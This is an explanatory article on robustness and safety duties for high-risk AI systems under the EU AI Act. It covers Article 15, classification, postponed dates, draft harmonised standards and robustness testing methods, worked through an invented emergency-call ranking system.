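# Technical robustness and safety of AI systems under EU rules: testing, fallbacks and components loaded at run time

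## What EU law requires, of which systems, and from when

Technical robustness and safety concerns whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when an input is garbled, a component breaks, conditions drift away from those it was trained on, or somebody attacks it. It also covers what happens when the system can no longer do so. The European Union first treated this as a matter of ethics and voluntary good practice. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI, makes it a legal duty for a limited class of products, known as high-risk AI systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the robustness rules, which will not bind anyone until December 2027.

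### The 2019 guidelines

The phrase "technical robustness and safety" comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel advising the European Commission, published in April 2019. It names one of the guidelines' seven requirements, which also include privacy and human oversight. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, a guide from an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology, quotes the group's definition, which says that developers should take a preventive approach so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm". The definition also covers changes in a system's surroundings and people or other machines that interact with it in bad faith.

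The group split the requirement into four parts:

- Resilience to attack and security, meaning protection of the training data, the model and the hardware and software underneath against people who want to corrupt or steal them.
- A fallback plan and general safety. The group's own examples of a fallback were a switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, and a request for a human operator before the system carries on.
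- Accuracy, including some indication of how likely errors are where the system cannot avoid them.
- Reliability and reproducibility. A reliable system works across a range of inputs and situations; a reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions.

The guidelines came with an assessment list, a set of questions for development teams to ask themselves, which the group revised in July 2020. One question was whether the system had a sufficient fallback plan for attacks and other unexpected situations. Using the list was voluntary, it set no pass mark, and nobody checked the answers.

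The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators around the world mostly produced. The binding rules do not keep all four parts of the earlier requirement. Accuracy and resilience to attack became duties, the latter under the name of cybersecurity. Reproducibility is no longer a separate item, leaving only a requirement that systems perform "consistently". The fallback plan, previously one of the four parts, is now an example of how one might meet the requirement.

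### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Most of the legal requirements are in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article's five paragraphs in full. They contain firm duties, qualified duties and suggestions.

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Because the duty covers the whole lifecycle, a system that passes its tests at release but later degrades is in breach.

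Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with metrology bodies and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It imposes no obligations on providers, but it does not excuse them from other requirements while those methods are missing.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. This accuracy requirement does not cover robustness, but Article 13, on information for users, requires the instructions to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could reduce either, according to the text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024.

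Paragraph 4 is the main provision on accidental failures. High-risk systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy (spare or duplicate parts that take over when the main ones fail), which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the paragraph requires neither redundancy nor such plans.

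The paragraph ends with a rule that applies only to systems that continue to learn after release. Their outputs can enter the data they learn from, so a biased output can become training data. Providers must eliminate that risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops that remain.

Recital 75 helps explain the terms in Article 15. Recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. The copy on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page includes "unexpected situations", which Article 15 omits, among the things a system should withstand. The recital also describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or works outside "certain predetermined boundaries". This assumes that someone has set the boundaries and that the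 system can detect when it has crossed them. The only fallback the recital mentions is stopping, which may be wrong for a service whose interruption does harm. The main text of Article 15 allows other kinds of fallback.

Paragraph 5 turns from accidents to attacks. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders who, without authorisation, exploit weaknesses in a system to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. There is no "as possible" here, although the following sentence softens the duty by asking for technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, those solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks peculiar to AI:

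- data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data;
- model poisoning, which does the same to a ready-made component that developers use in training;
- adversarial examples, inputs built to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information that should stay secret.

The list ends with "model flaws", a catch-all. Recital 76 also covers the ordinary computing infrastructure the AI runs on, which may be easier to attack than the model.

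A fallback is optional, since the rules list it only as a means that "may" be used, but the system must still be "as resilient as possible". A provider who leaves out a feasible fallback would have to show that the system was as resilient as possible without it, which will be hard to argue for many systems. No court has ruled on the point, because the rules do not yet apply. How much "as possible" requires is disputed and will depend partly on harmonised standards, the European standards that give a presumption of compliance.

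### Providers, deployers and the model inside the system

The provider is responsible for ensuring that a system has the properties described in Article 15. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Eduverse's copy of the Act's opening chapter as amended in July 2026, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge. It defines the deployer as whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A provider outside the EU is still covered if it sells into the EU.

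A provider who breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, and suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Suspending use will be difficult for a deployer that cannot do without the system even briefly, which is a good reason to ask about fallbacks before buying.

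A deployer, importer or other third party can take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the three ways this can happen: the third party puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer treated as the provider of that system, but it must normally still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

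The Act also distinguishes an AI system from an AI model. A model is the trained component, such as a speech recogniser or a large language model. A system is the complete product people use, which combines one or more models with the interface, the surrounding software and the connections to other tools. Article 15 applies to the system. Models have their own chapter of the Act, which covers only general-purpose models (those capable of a wide range of tasks). In that chapter, Article 55 places a separate cybersecurity duty on providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class.

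A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model is responsible for failures that begin in a component it did not make and may be unable to inspect. Under Article 25(4), in the wording the European Union adopted in July 2026, anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs in order to comply. Breach of this obligation now carries a fine. The obligation does not cover parts that third parties release to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the part is a general-purpose model. A provider who downloads an open-source add-on from a public repository therefore still bears the whole duty under Article 15, but no one is obliged to explain to it how the add-on behaves.

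### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act (original text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page) sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second covers stand-alone systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, in eight areas ranging from biometrics and recruitment to the courts.

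A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it qualifies for what the Commission calls the filter. The provider must show that the system does not materially influence decisions because all it does is perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasoning and register the system.

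The intended purpose is what counts throughout, and the provider sets it through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation taken together. The European Commission would disregard a clause excluding high-risk uses if the provider's examples or positioning of the product promote them.

On the product route, the European Union changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. However, it now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. New paragraphs in Article 6 also exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

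The recitals present this as a narrowing, but on the wording of the articles it is a modest one, because the failure test remains and overrides the exclusion. Software that shortens the wait for a lift looks like performance optimisation, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. The overriding paragraph mentions health and safety but not property, so an efficiency tool whose failure could only damage goods may have a better case for exemption than before. A provider still has to work out what happens when its component fails before it can claim that Article 15 does not apply.

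The European Union made a larger change for machinery, moving it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, so their requirements have to come from sector law. A maker of AI-controlled industrial robots will therefore look for its robustness duties in the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 15 and neighbouring articles to that regulation's Annex III, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, makers may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

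The Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those of Article 15, for Section A products where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

### The invented emergency-call system

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI system to regional emergency centres, which answer calls to 112, the European emergency number. The system transcribes each call as the caller speaks, ranks the waiting calls by urgency, and shows the ranking to a human dispatcher, who decides whom to send where. While it runs, it loads language adapters, small add-on model files that tune the speech recogniser to a particular language or dialect. It also uses a map tool that turns a spoken description of a place into coordinates. The company is the provider and each emergency centre is a deployer.

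The system is invented, but similar tools exist. In 2024 the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) ran ten pilots to test AI in emergency centres. EENA's *AI Special Project Final Report* lists the areas studied as transcription and translation, call triage, and noise cancellation.

Annex III, point 5(d), in the wording on Statewatch's *Annex I* page, covers AI systems "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as well as systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them. It clearly covers ranking calls by urgency. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists an almost identical system, which assigns a level of urgency to 112 calls, as an example of a high-risk use.

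The provider of the invented system might try to avoid these requirements in three ways, but the Annex III part of the European Commission's draft guidelines rules out each of them.

It could not rely on the fact that the dispatcher takes every decision, because human involvement does not affect whether a purpose is on the list. In one of the draft's examples, the Commission counts as high-risk a tool that only alerts a call-taker to life-threatening calls in the queue and leaves the decision to the human. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the presence of oversight cannot also be the reason a system is not high-risk.

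The Commission takes a narrow view of the filter that a provider might use to avoid high-risk classification. In its view, a tool that attaches a score or ranking to its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that evaluates the individual case does more than prepare for an assessment.

Selling the transcriber and the ranker as two products would not necessarily limit the high-risk duties to the ranker. Transcription alone is not high-risk, and the Commission places a tool that transcribes poor-quality emergency calls and picks out keywords outside point 5(d) because it does not evaluate or classify the call. But the draft guidelines treat such combinations as a single system wherever their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This is expressly meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules through product design, and the same principle applies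 to AI agents that work through linked actions.

The same reasoning applies to components loaded at run time. A language adapter is part of the high-risk system because it changes the transcript used for the ranking, so a bad adapter for one dialect can push its speakers down the queue. The map tool is a less clear case. It is part of the system if the location it provides affects the ranking. If it only marks the location on the dispatcher's screen, the provider could argue that it is separable, but that argument looks weak if ambulances are sent to the marked location.

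The Commission published these guidelines as a draft in May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, took comments until 23 July. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines' status hardly matters for the core of the invented system, because point 5(d) is clear enough without them, but it matters more for the map tool. Some triage software qualifies as a medical device, which can make it high-risk through the product route instead. The invented system is assumed not to be a medical device.

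### The dates

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and from August 2027 for those in products. The European Union postponed both dates because the standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the rules came late.

| Type of system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
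| Systems in products under Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in machinery | Not directly; matching rules under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, if intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard exists so far despite the extra time. It covers quality management, and the rest are still under development. A provider aiming for December 2027 has to begin its design and testing without them.

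The exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline may keep selling that model afterwards with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. This helps the invented system only to a limited extent. Many of its customers are public authorities, so a version released in early 2027 would have to comply by August 2030 even if its design never changed. Some countries let private organisations answer emergency calls, and a product made only for those organisations is less clearly subject to the 2030 deadline. In either case, a significant design change would end the exemption sooner, so a provider whose system keeps loading new adapters will have to be able to show that none of them amounted to such a change.

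## Turning the legal wording into requirements that can be tested

Testing a system requires deciding what to measure, under which conditions, and what value counts as a pass. Article 15 specifies none of these for robustness, so the provider has to write the testable requirements itself. Harmonised standards will cover only part of that work.

### Why the Act cannot be tested as written

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's terms with those of machine-learning research and finds that they often do not match.

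One problem is that the AI Act sorts failures by cause, with accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. In the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the definition of a cyber threat covers any event that could disrupt a network or information system, whether or not anyone intended it. Article 42 of the AI Act nevertheless treats a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act as meeting the AI Act's narrower cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers that requirement.

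The split is also hard to apply in practice. When the audio reaching the invented emergency-call system breaks up, nobody knows at first whether a phone mast has failed or somebody is jamming the line, yet the strictness of the duty may depend on the cause. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible", a phrase the Act applies only to accidents, as slightly stricter than the duty to withstand attacks. They argue that accidental causes are mainly within the provider's control. That is true of a software bug, but a provider has no more control over a storm than over an attacker. The provider can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying in each requirement the disturbance the system must handle, whatever its cause.

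A second problem is that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while researchers mostly develop and test their methods on models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. A system can fail even if each component passes. Suppose that the invented system's speech recogniser loses the decisive words in 0.6% of urgent calls, and that its ranking model places 0.6% of correctly transcribed urgent calls too low. Each component would pass a limit of 1%, but if every loss of decisive words leads to a wrong rank, the system misses about 1.2% of urgent calls and fails. Components can also make up for each other's errors, so the provider needs to test the complete system as well.

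The Act leaves some words undefined, including "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes specific, so that for robustness it means "as resilient as possible". Even this does not require maximum resilience in every case, because Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

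"Consistently" is harder to define, because some variation is unavoidable and the Act does not indicate how much is too much. One possible reading is low variance, which researchers often use to measure steadiness and which means that a metric stays close to its own average over a period. Low variance is not sufficient, however, because a system that misses a tenth of urgent calls every month would also have it. It makes more sense to set a limit that the system must meet in every period.

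"Lifecycle" could mean the same as "lifetime", the word used in Article 12 on record-keeping, or it could cover everything from the first design to decommissioning. The longer reading fits poorly with Article 2(8), which exempts development and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions. The ambiguity matters less for testing, because both readings include the time the system is in use.

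### The case for open wording

Nolte and colleagues also argue that the law could hardly be exact, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each new defence. A promise of complete protection would therefore be false.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on the task, the data and the type of model, and so is not a fixed property. Resistance to manipulated inputs is crucial for a self-driving car, but may not matter to an epidemiologist who uses a model to forecast the spread of a virus. A single numerical threshold in the Act would be too lax for some products and impossible for others to meet, and lawmakers would have to amend it as the technology improved.

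These are good reasons for open wording in a law that covers both lifts and recruitment software, but weaker reasons for vague standards, which are supposed to supply the detail the law leaves out. Tamponi and colleagues expect standards written for all sectors to leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests to which providers could contribute.

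The drafts so far support their concern. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the two European bodies that are writing the AI Act standards, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the final version doesn't specify them either, a provider that fully follows the standard will still have to choose and defend its own levels.

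### How to write a testable requirement

The first step is to state the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users, environment and connected systems for which the provider says the system works. For the invented system, these would include the supported languages, the phone line quality, the highest expected call volume, the versions of the language adapters and the map tool, and the dispatchers' training. A provider could make every later requirement easy to pass by defining the conditions narrowly, but the intended purpose limits how narrow they can be. A product sold to rank emergency calls has to cope with people who whisper, scream or call 112 from beside a motorway.

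The provider then lists the hazards and faults that could arise under those conditions. The draft risk management standard starts with the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then covers the features of the system that create risk, and then the hazards. It also distinguishes a hazard from the harm it can lead to. In the invented system, the hazard might be an adapter trained on too little speech from one region. A caller from that region describes a stroke, the recogniser mistranscribes the call, the call drops down the queue, and the ambulance comes late. Tracing these steps helps the provider choose what to measure. Here, a transcript error does harm by changing the call's rank in the queue, so it is better to test the rank than the transcript.

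Foreseeable misuse also belongs on the list. In the draft, it includes unintentional behaviour, such as when a dispatcher stops reading transcripts because the ranking is usually right.

Tamponi and colleagues divide the next step into two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is which aspect of performance must stay stable, and the answer depends on which errors do the most harm. In their example, a filter that selects videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some good videos. A shop trying to detect shoplifters may prefer high recall, meaning that it misses few thieves, and accept some false alerts.

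Whether a system looks robust can depend on the choice of metric. Suppose the invented system handles 10,000 test calls, of which 500 are urgent. It misses 5 of the urgent calls on clear lines and 50 on noisy lines. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, which looks like excellent robustness, but the share of urgent calls missed rises from 1% to 10%. Nolte and colleagues warn that a provider could pick a metric because it makes the product look good, so the requirement should fix the metric before anyone sees the results.

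To answer "robustness to what", a requirement needs to name specific disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues reject instructions such as "robust to dissimilar inputs", because a model may cope well with varied inputs from its own field and fail completely on others. "Robust to poor audio" has the same defect. A tester needs to know the kind of noise, how loud it is and how much of the signal is missing.

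To set the threshold, Tamponi and colleagues first measure performance under normal conditions and then decide how far it may fall, allowing a smaller fall where the risk is higher. For an emergency service, an upper limit on the error rate is more useful, because a missed call harms the caller whatever the baseline was. The limit should also apply separately to each important group of callers and each disturbance. Suppose that one language accounts for 5% of urgent calls, and the system misses 10% of those calls but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is just under 1%, but speakers of that language are twenty times as likely as other callers to have an urgent call missed. Under Annex IV of the Act, providers already have to document accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used.

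Finally, the provider records why it chose the limit and what evidence it relied on. Without that record, an assessor can check whether the system meets the limit but can't judge whether the limit is appropriate.

### Three requirements for the invented system

The figures below are invented. A call is "urgent" if at least two of three experienced dispatchers, listening to the recording independently, would put it in the top class. An urgent call is "missed" if the system ranks it lower.

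1. In each supported language, the system misses at most 1% of urgent calls when there is traffic, wind or other voices in the background, as long as the speech is at least 5 decibels louder than the noise and no more than 5% of the audio is missing. Under the same conditions it places at most 15% of non-urgent calls in the top class.
2. When a language adapter is missing, damaged or meant for a different language, the system marks the call as unranked within five seconds of the caller's first words, in at least 99% of such calls.
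3. At five times the call volume of the previous year's busiest hour, the system ranks 99% of calls within ten seconds of the caller's first full sentence, and still misses at most 1% of urgent calls.

Without its second sentence, the first requirement could be met by a system that put every call in the top class. Such a system would never miss an urgent call, but its ranking would be useless.

The provider might justify the 1% limit by comparing the delays it allows with those that urgent callers suffer when the centre takes calls in order of arrival. At a centre with 10,000 urgent calls a year, up to 100 would be ranked too low. If one call in ten has to wait for a dispatcher, about ten people a year would wait longer than they should. The limit may be defensible if the ranking saves many more people than that from a dangerous wait, but it is too loose if the ranking saves only a handful.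 The estimate of ten is also probably too low, since queues build up during storms and major accidents, when lines are likely to be at their worst.

The second requirement allows the system to leave a call unranked, but not to rank it from a transcript in the wrong language. This is because a false low rank can leave a caller much worse off than having no system at all, while an unranked caller is no worse off as long as dispatchers take unranked calls in order of arrival.

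The third requirement omits the cause of the surge because either a storm or somebody flooding the centre with automated calls can overload the system. The provider can use the same load test as evidence under both paragraphs of Article 15, but it will need other tests for attackers who do more than increase call volume.

Each requirement should also state how certain the result has to be. A system with a true miss rate of almost 6% would still catch every call in a test of 50 urgent calls about one time in twenty.

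### Where the harmonised standards stand

Following a standard is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities have to show that the system doesn't comply, whereas otherwise the provider has to show that it does. This advantage begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, with separate items for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards, which were originally due by April 2025. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and national standards bodies and others comment on it during a public enquiry.

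| Subject | Standard | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In development |
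| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 came into force. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it to Article 17, on quality management. Even full compliance with the standard does not create a presumption that the provider's product is robust.

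The cybersecurity draft is further along than the one on robustness. Its scope, as given on the Lithuanian standards body's page (LSD's *prEN 18282* (2026)), closely follows the wording of Article 15(5) but adds organisational measures, which that paragraph does not mention. Nolte and colleagues had pointed out that the Act expressly requires such measures against accidents but not against attacks.

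Robustness and accuracy originally shared a draft, Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series, but the committee has since separated them. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a separate Part 4 on accuracy. The German standards body DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives the registration date for Part 5 on robustness but lists no draft.

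The quality management draft went to enquiry in autumn 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard about a year later. At the same pace, a robustness draft would have to reach enquiry around the end of 2026 for the standard to be in place when the rules start to apply in December 2027. That looks unlikely. Tamponi and colleagues found only one document on robustness that the European bodies had already adopted, a technical report on neural networks, and judged it highly generic.

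### The fast track and the objections to it

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their procedure through exceptional measures meant to deliver the main AI standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If a draft won approval at the enquiry, the bodies could publish it without the usual formal vote and would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. Two weeks earlier, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports, the boards had also put off new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

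Several members of the committee objected. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, critics said that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the consensus that gives standards their authority, and some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. Supporters replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The supporters are right that outsiders can still comment, but a comment has much less value if nobody has to act on it before publication. If an engineer pointed out that a test in a draft missed an important kind of fault, the fast track would let the bodies publish the standard with the defect, and providers could rely on it until the next version appeared.

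The European Commission's review of each standard before citation is a partial safeguard. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it would check whether each standard guarantees the level of protection the Act requires, but that it has no power to interfere with technical content once a standard meets its legal objectives. The Commission should therefore notice if a standard omits a legal requirement, but it may be less likely to notice a weak test. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

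On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. A provider that cannot see how the committee arrived at a threshold or a test will find it hard to judge whether it suits the provider's product. Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright keeps the standards from being freely available.

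### Spain's guide as interim help

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to robustness that providers can use in the meantime. It came from a pilot scheme in which companies, technical advisers and likely future supervisors worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide covers the choice of metrics, backup plans, systems that continue to learn and technical documentation, and includes a self-assessment questionnaire. It is not legally binding, and following it creates no presumption of compliance.

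Its examples are useful for setting thresholds. For an AI-controlled insulin pump, AESIA uses a limit from outside the AI field, the manufacturer's recommended dose range, which the dose must stay within however the inputs vary. For a system that detects false reports, AESIA treats labelling a genuine complaint as false as the more serious error, because nobody would then deal with the complaint properly. A provider of the invented emergency-call system could similarly argue that missing an urgent call is worse than raising a false alarm.

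The guide dates from December 2025, before the amendments of July 2026, and AESIA planned to update it once the EU had adopted them. The December text still names prEN 18229-2 as the future standard for accuracy and robustness, but the relevant parts are now Parts 4 and 5.

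## Testing against errors, faults and changed conditions

A limit such as "at most 1% of urgent calls missed" is useful only if the provider can test whether the system meets it. That depends on what the provider does to the system during the test, how many cases the test includes, and how closely those cases resemble real calls. Attacks need different tests from accidents such as noise or broken cables, because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make the system fail.

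### The Spanish guide's procedure

The guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, divides a robustness assessment into six steps:

1. Set the robustness objectives and the metrics that will show whether the system meets them.
2. Plan the experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods or a mixture.
3. Run the experiments and record the results, the datasets and the system's outputs.
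4. Analyse the results against the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the results, both in aggregate and as a trend over successive rounds.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, return to whichever step can cure the problem, and repeat until the system reaches the goal.

The guide applies this to a system that helps police detect false crime reports. Its risk analysis found that a few stray keywords might make the system misclassify a report. To test for this, the provider takes equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, and a broad list of Spanish words. It makes new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of the words (ten words in a 200-word report), then compares how the system classifies the originals and the altered versions.

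The test is easy to run and needs no new labels as long as the changes leave the right answer the same, but random changes don't guarantee that. If one of the ten words is "not", or the name of the stolen object, the altered report may need a different classification, and a system that ignored the change would then be wrong. Many of the altered reports will also be nonsense that no citizen would write. A provider could have people check a sample of them, or use more realistic changes such as typing errors and synonyms. Tamponi and colleagues note that testers can alter characters, words or whole sentences. The Spanish example covers only words.

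A sample with equal numbers of true and false reports gives the tester enough of both, but the combined result then describes a mixture that no police station receives. Separate figures for each kind of report are better. The share of true reports that flip to "false" matters most, since AESIA regards that as the more serious error. The example sets no limit on that share, so the provider would have to set one in step 1.

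### What statistical, formal and empirical methods can prove

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Part 1 is an overview, Part 2 deals with formal methods and Part 3 deals with statistical methods. The version of Part 3 from the standards body ISO (2025) is still a draft.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost or limit |
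|---|---|---|
| Statistical | A failure rate for a defined population of inputs, at a stated level of confidence | Needs many independent, representative cases; cannot rule out a rare failure |
| Formal | That no input in a mathematically defined region breaks a stated property | Heavy computation; needs an exact description of the disturbance |
| Empirical | How the system behaved in the scenarios tried, such as a field trial | Supports few conclusions beyond those scenarios; relies on expert judgement |

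A formal method checks a whole region of inputs at once. Suppose a provider wants to know whether any small change in brightness can make an image classifier change its label from "car" to something else. One technique, abstract interpretation, replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that could result. If "car" scores highest even in the worst case, it does so for every image in the region, including untested ones. Another technique expresses the network's calculations as constraints and uses a solver to search for a counterexample.

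This method involves a trade-off between precision and scale. According to AESIA, simple ranges can handle millions of neurons per second but are imprecise, so the method may fail to prove a property that the network has. Tighter calculations prove more but become impractical for large networks. The method also requires a formula for the disturbance, which exists for a change in brightness but not for a caller's panic.

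AESIA defines formal methods as proving a mathematical property over a domain. In its example, the provider builds a function from word frequencies that correctly classifies a control group of police reports, then compares the system's classifications with the function's. Agreement is useful evidence, but comparing two classifiers on selected reports does not prove such a property.

Most robustness proofs are local, meaning that they cover only inputs close to one tested input. In AESIA's example, the system must still recognise a car in a photograph after the image is rotated by five degrees. Proving this guarantees nothing about other photographs. A global property holds for every valid input, which is a much stronger guarantee, but someone must first define which inputs are valid. That is manageable for a form with ten numerical fields but very hard for audio, where a single sample of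 the sound wave has no meaning by itself. AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to check both local and global properties, as far as the state of the art for their type of model allows. For the invented emergency-call system, a global proof about speech is not feasible, so most of the evidence will have to be statistical. The provider could still prove properties of the system's simpler parts, such as the rule that a call without a valid language adapter never receives a rank.

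### Noise, missing data, shifted conditions and broken parts

Noise is unwanted variation in an otherwise valid input. The cleanest test uses what ISO calls minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the disturbance. For the invented system, the tester takes a clear recording of an urgent call, mixes in traffic noise at a measured volume, and checks whether the call's rank changes. Raising the volume in steps shows the level at which performance begins to collapse. People beside a motorway also raise their voices and repeat themselves, so a calm recording with added traffic noise only approximates a real call, and the provider needs some genuine roadside calls as well.

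The provider needs a similar test for missing data, in which it deletes parts of complete records whose right answers it knows. The pattern of the deletions matters as much as the amount. The first requirement for the invented system allows 5% of the audio to be missing. In a one-minute call, that could mean hundreds of tiny gaps that hardly affect the transcript, or one three-second gap that removes the words "he's not breathing". Phone networks tend to lose audio in bursts, so a test with evenly scattered gaps would make the system seem more robust than it is.

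AESIA describes two ways to handle missing data in a system that ranks employees for promotion. One alerts staff to employees who have less information on file than average, so that staff can complete the records. The other produces an alternative ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on colleagues whose records are complete. The estimates work only if employees with incomplete records are similar to those colleagues. They may not be similar if most of the gaps are in records from a company that the employer recently bought, and a test that deletes data from randomly chosen employees would not reveal this problem.

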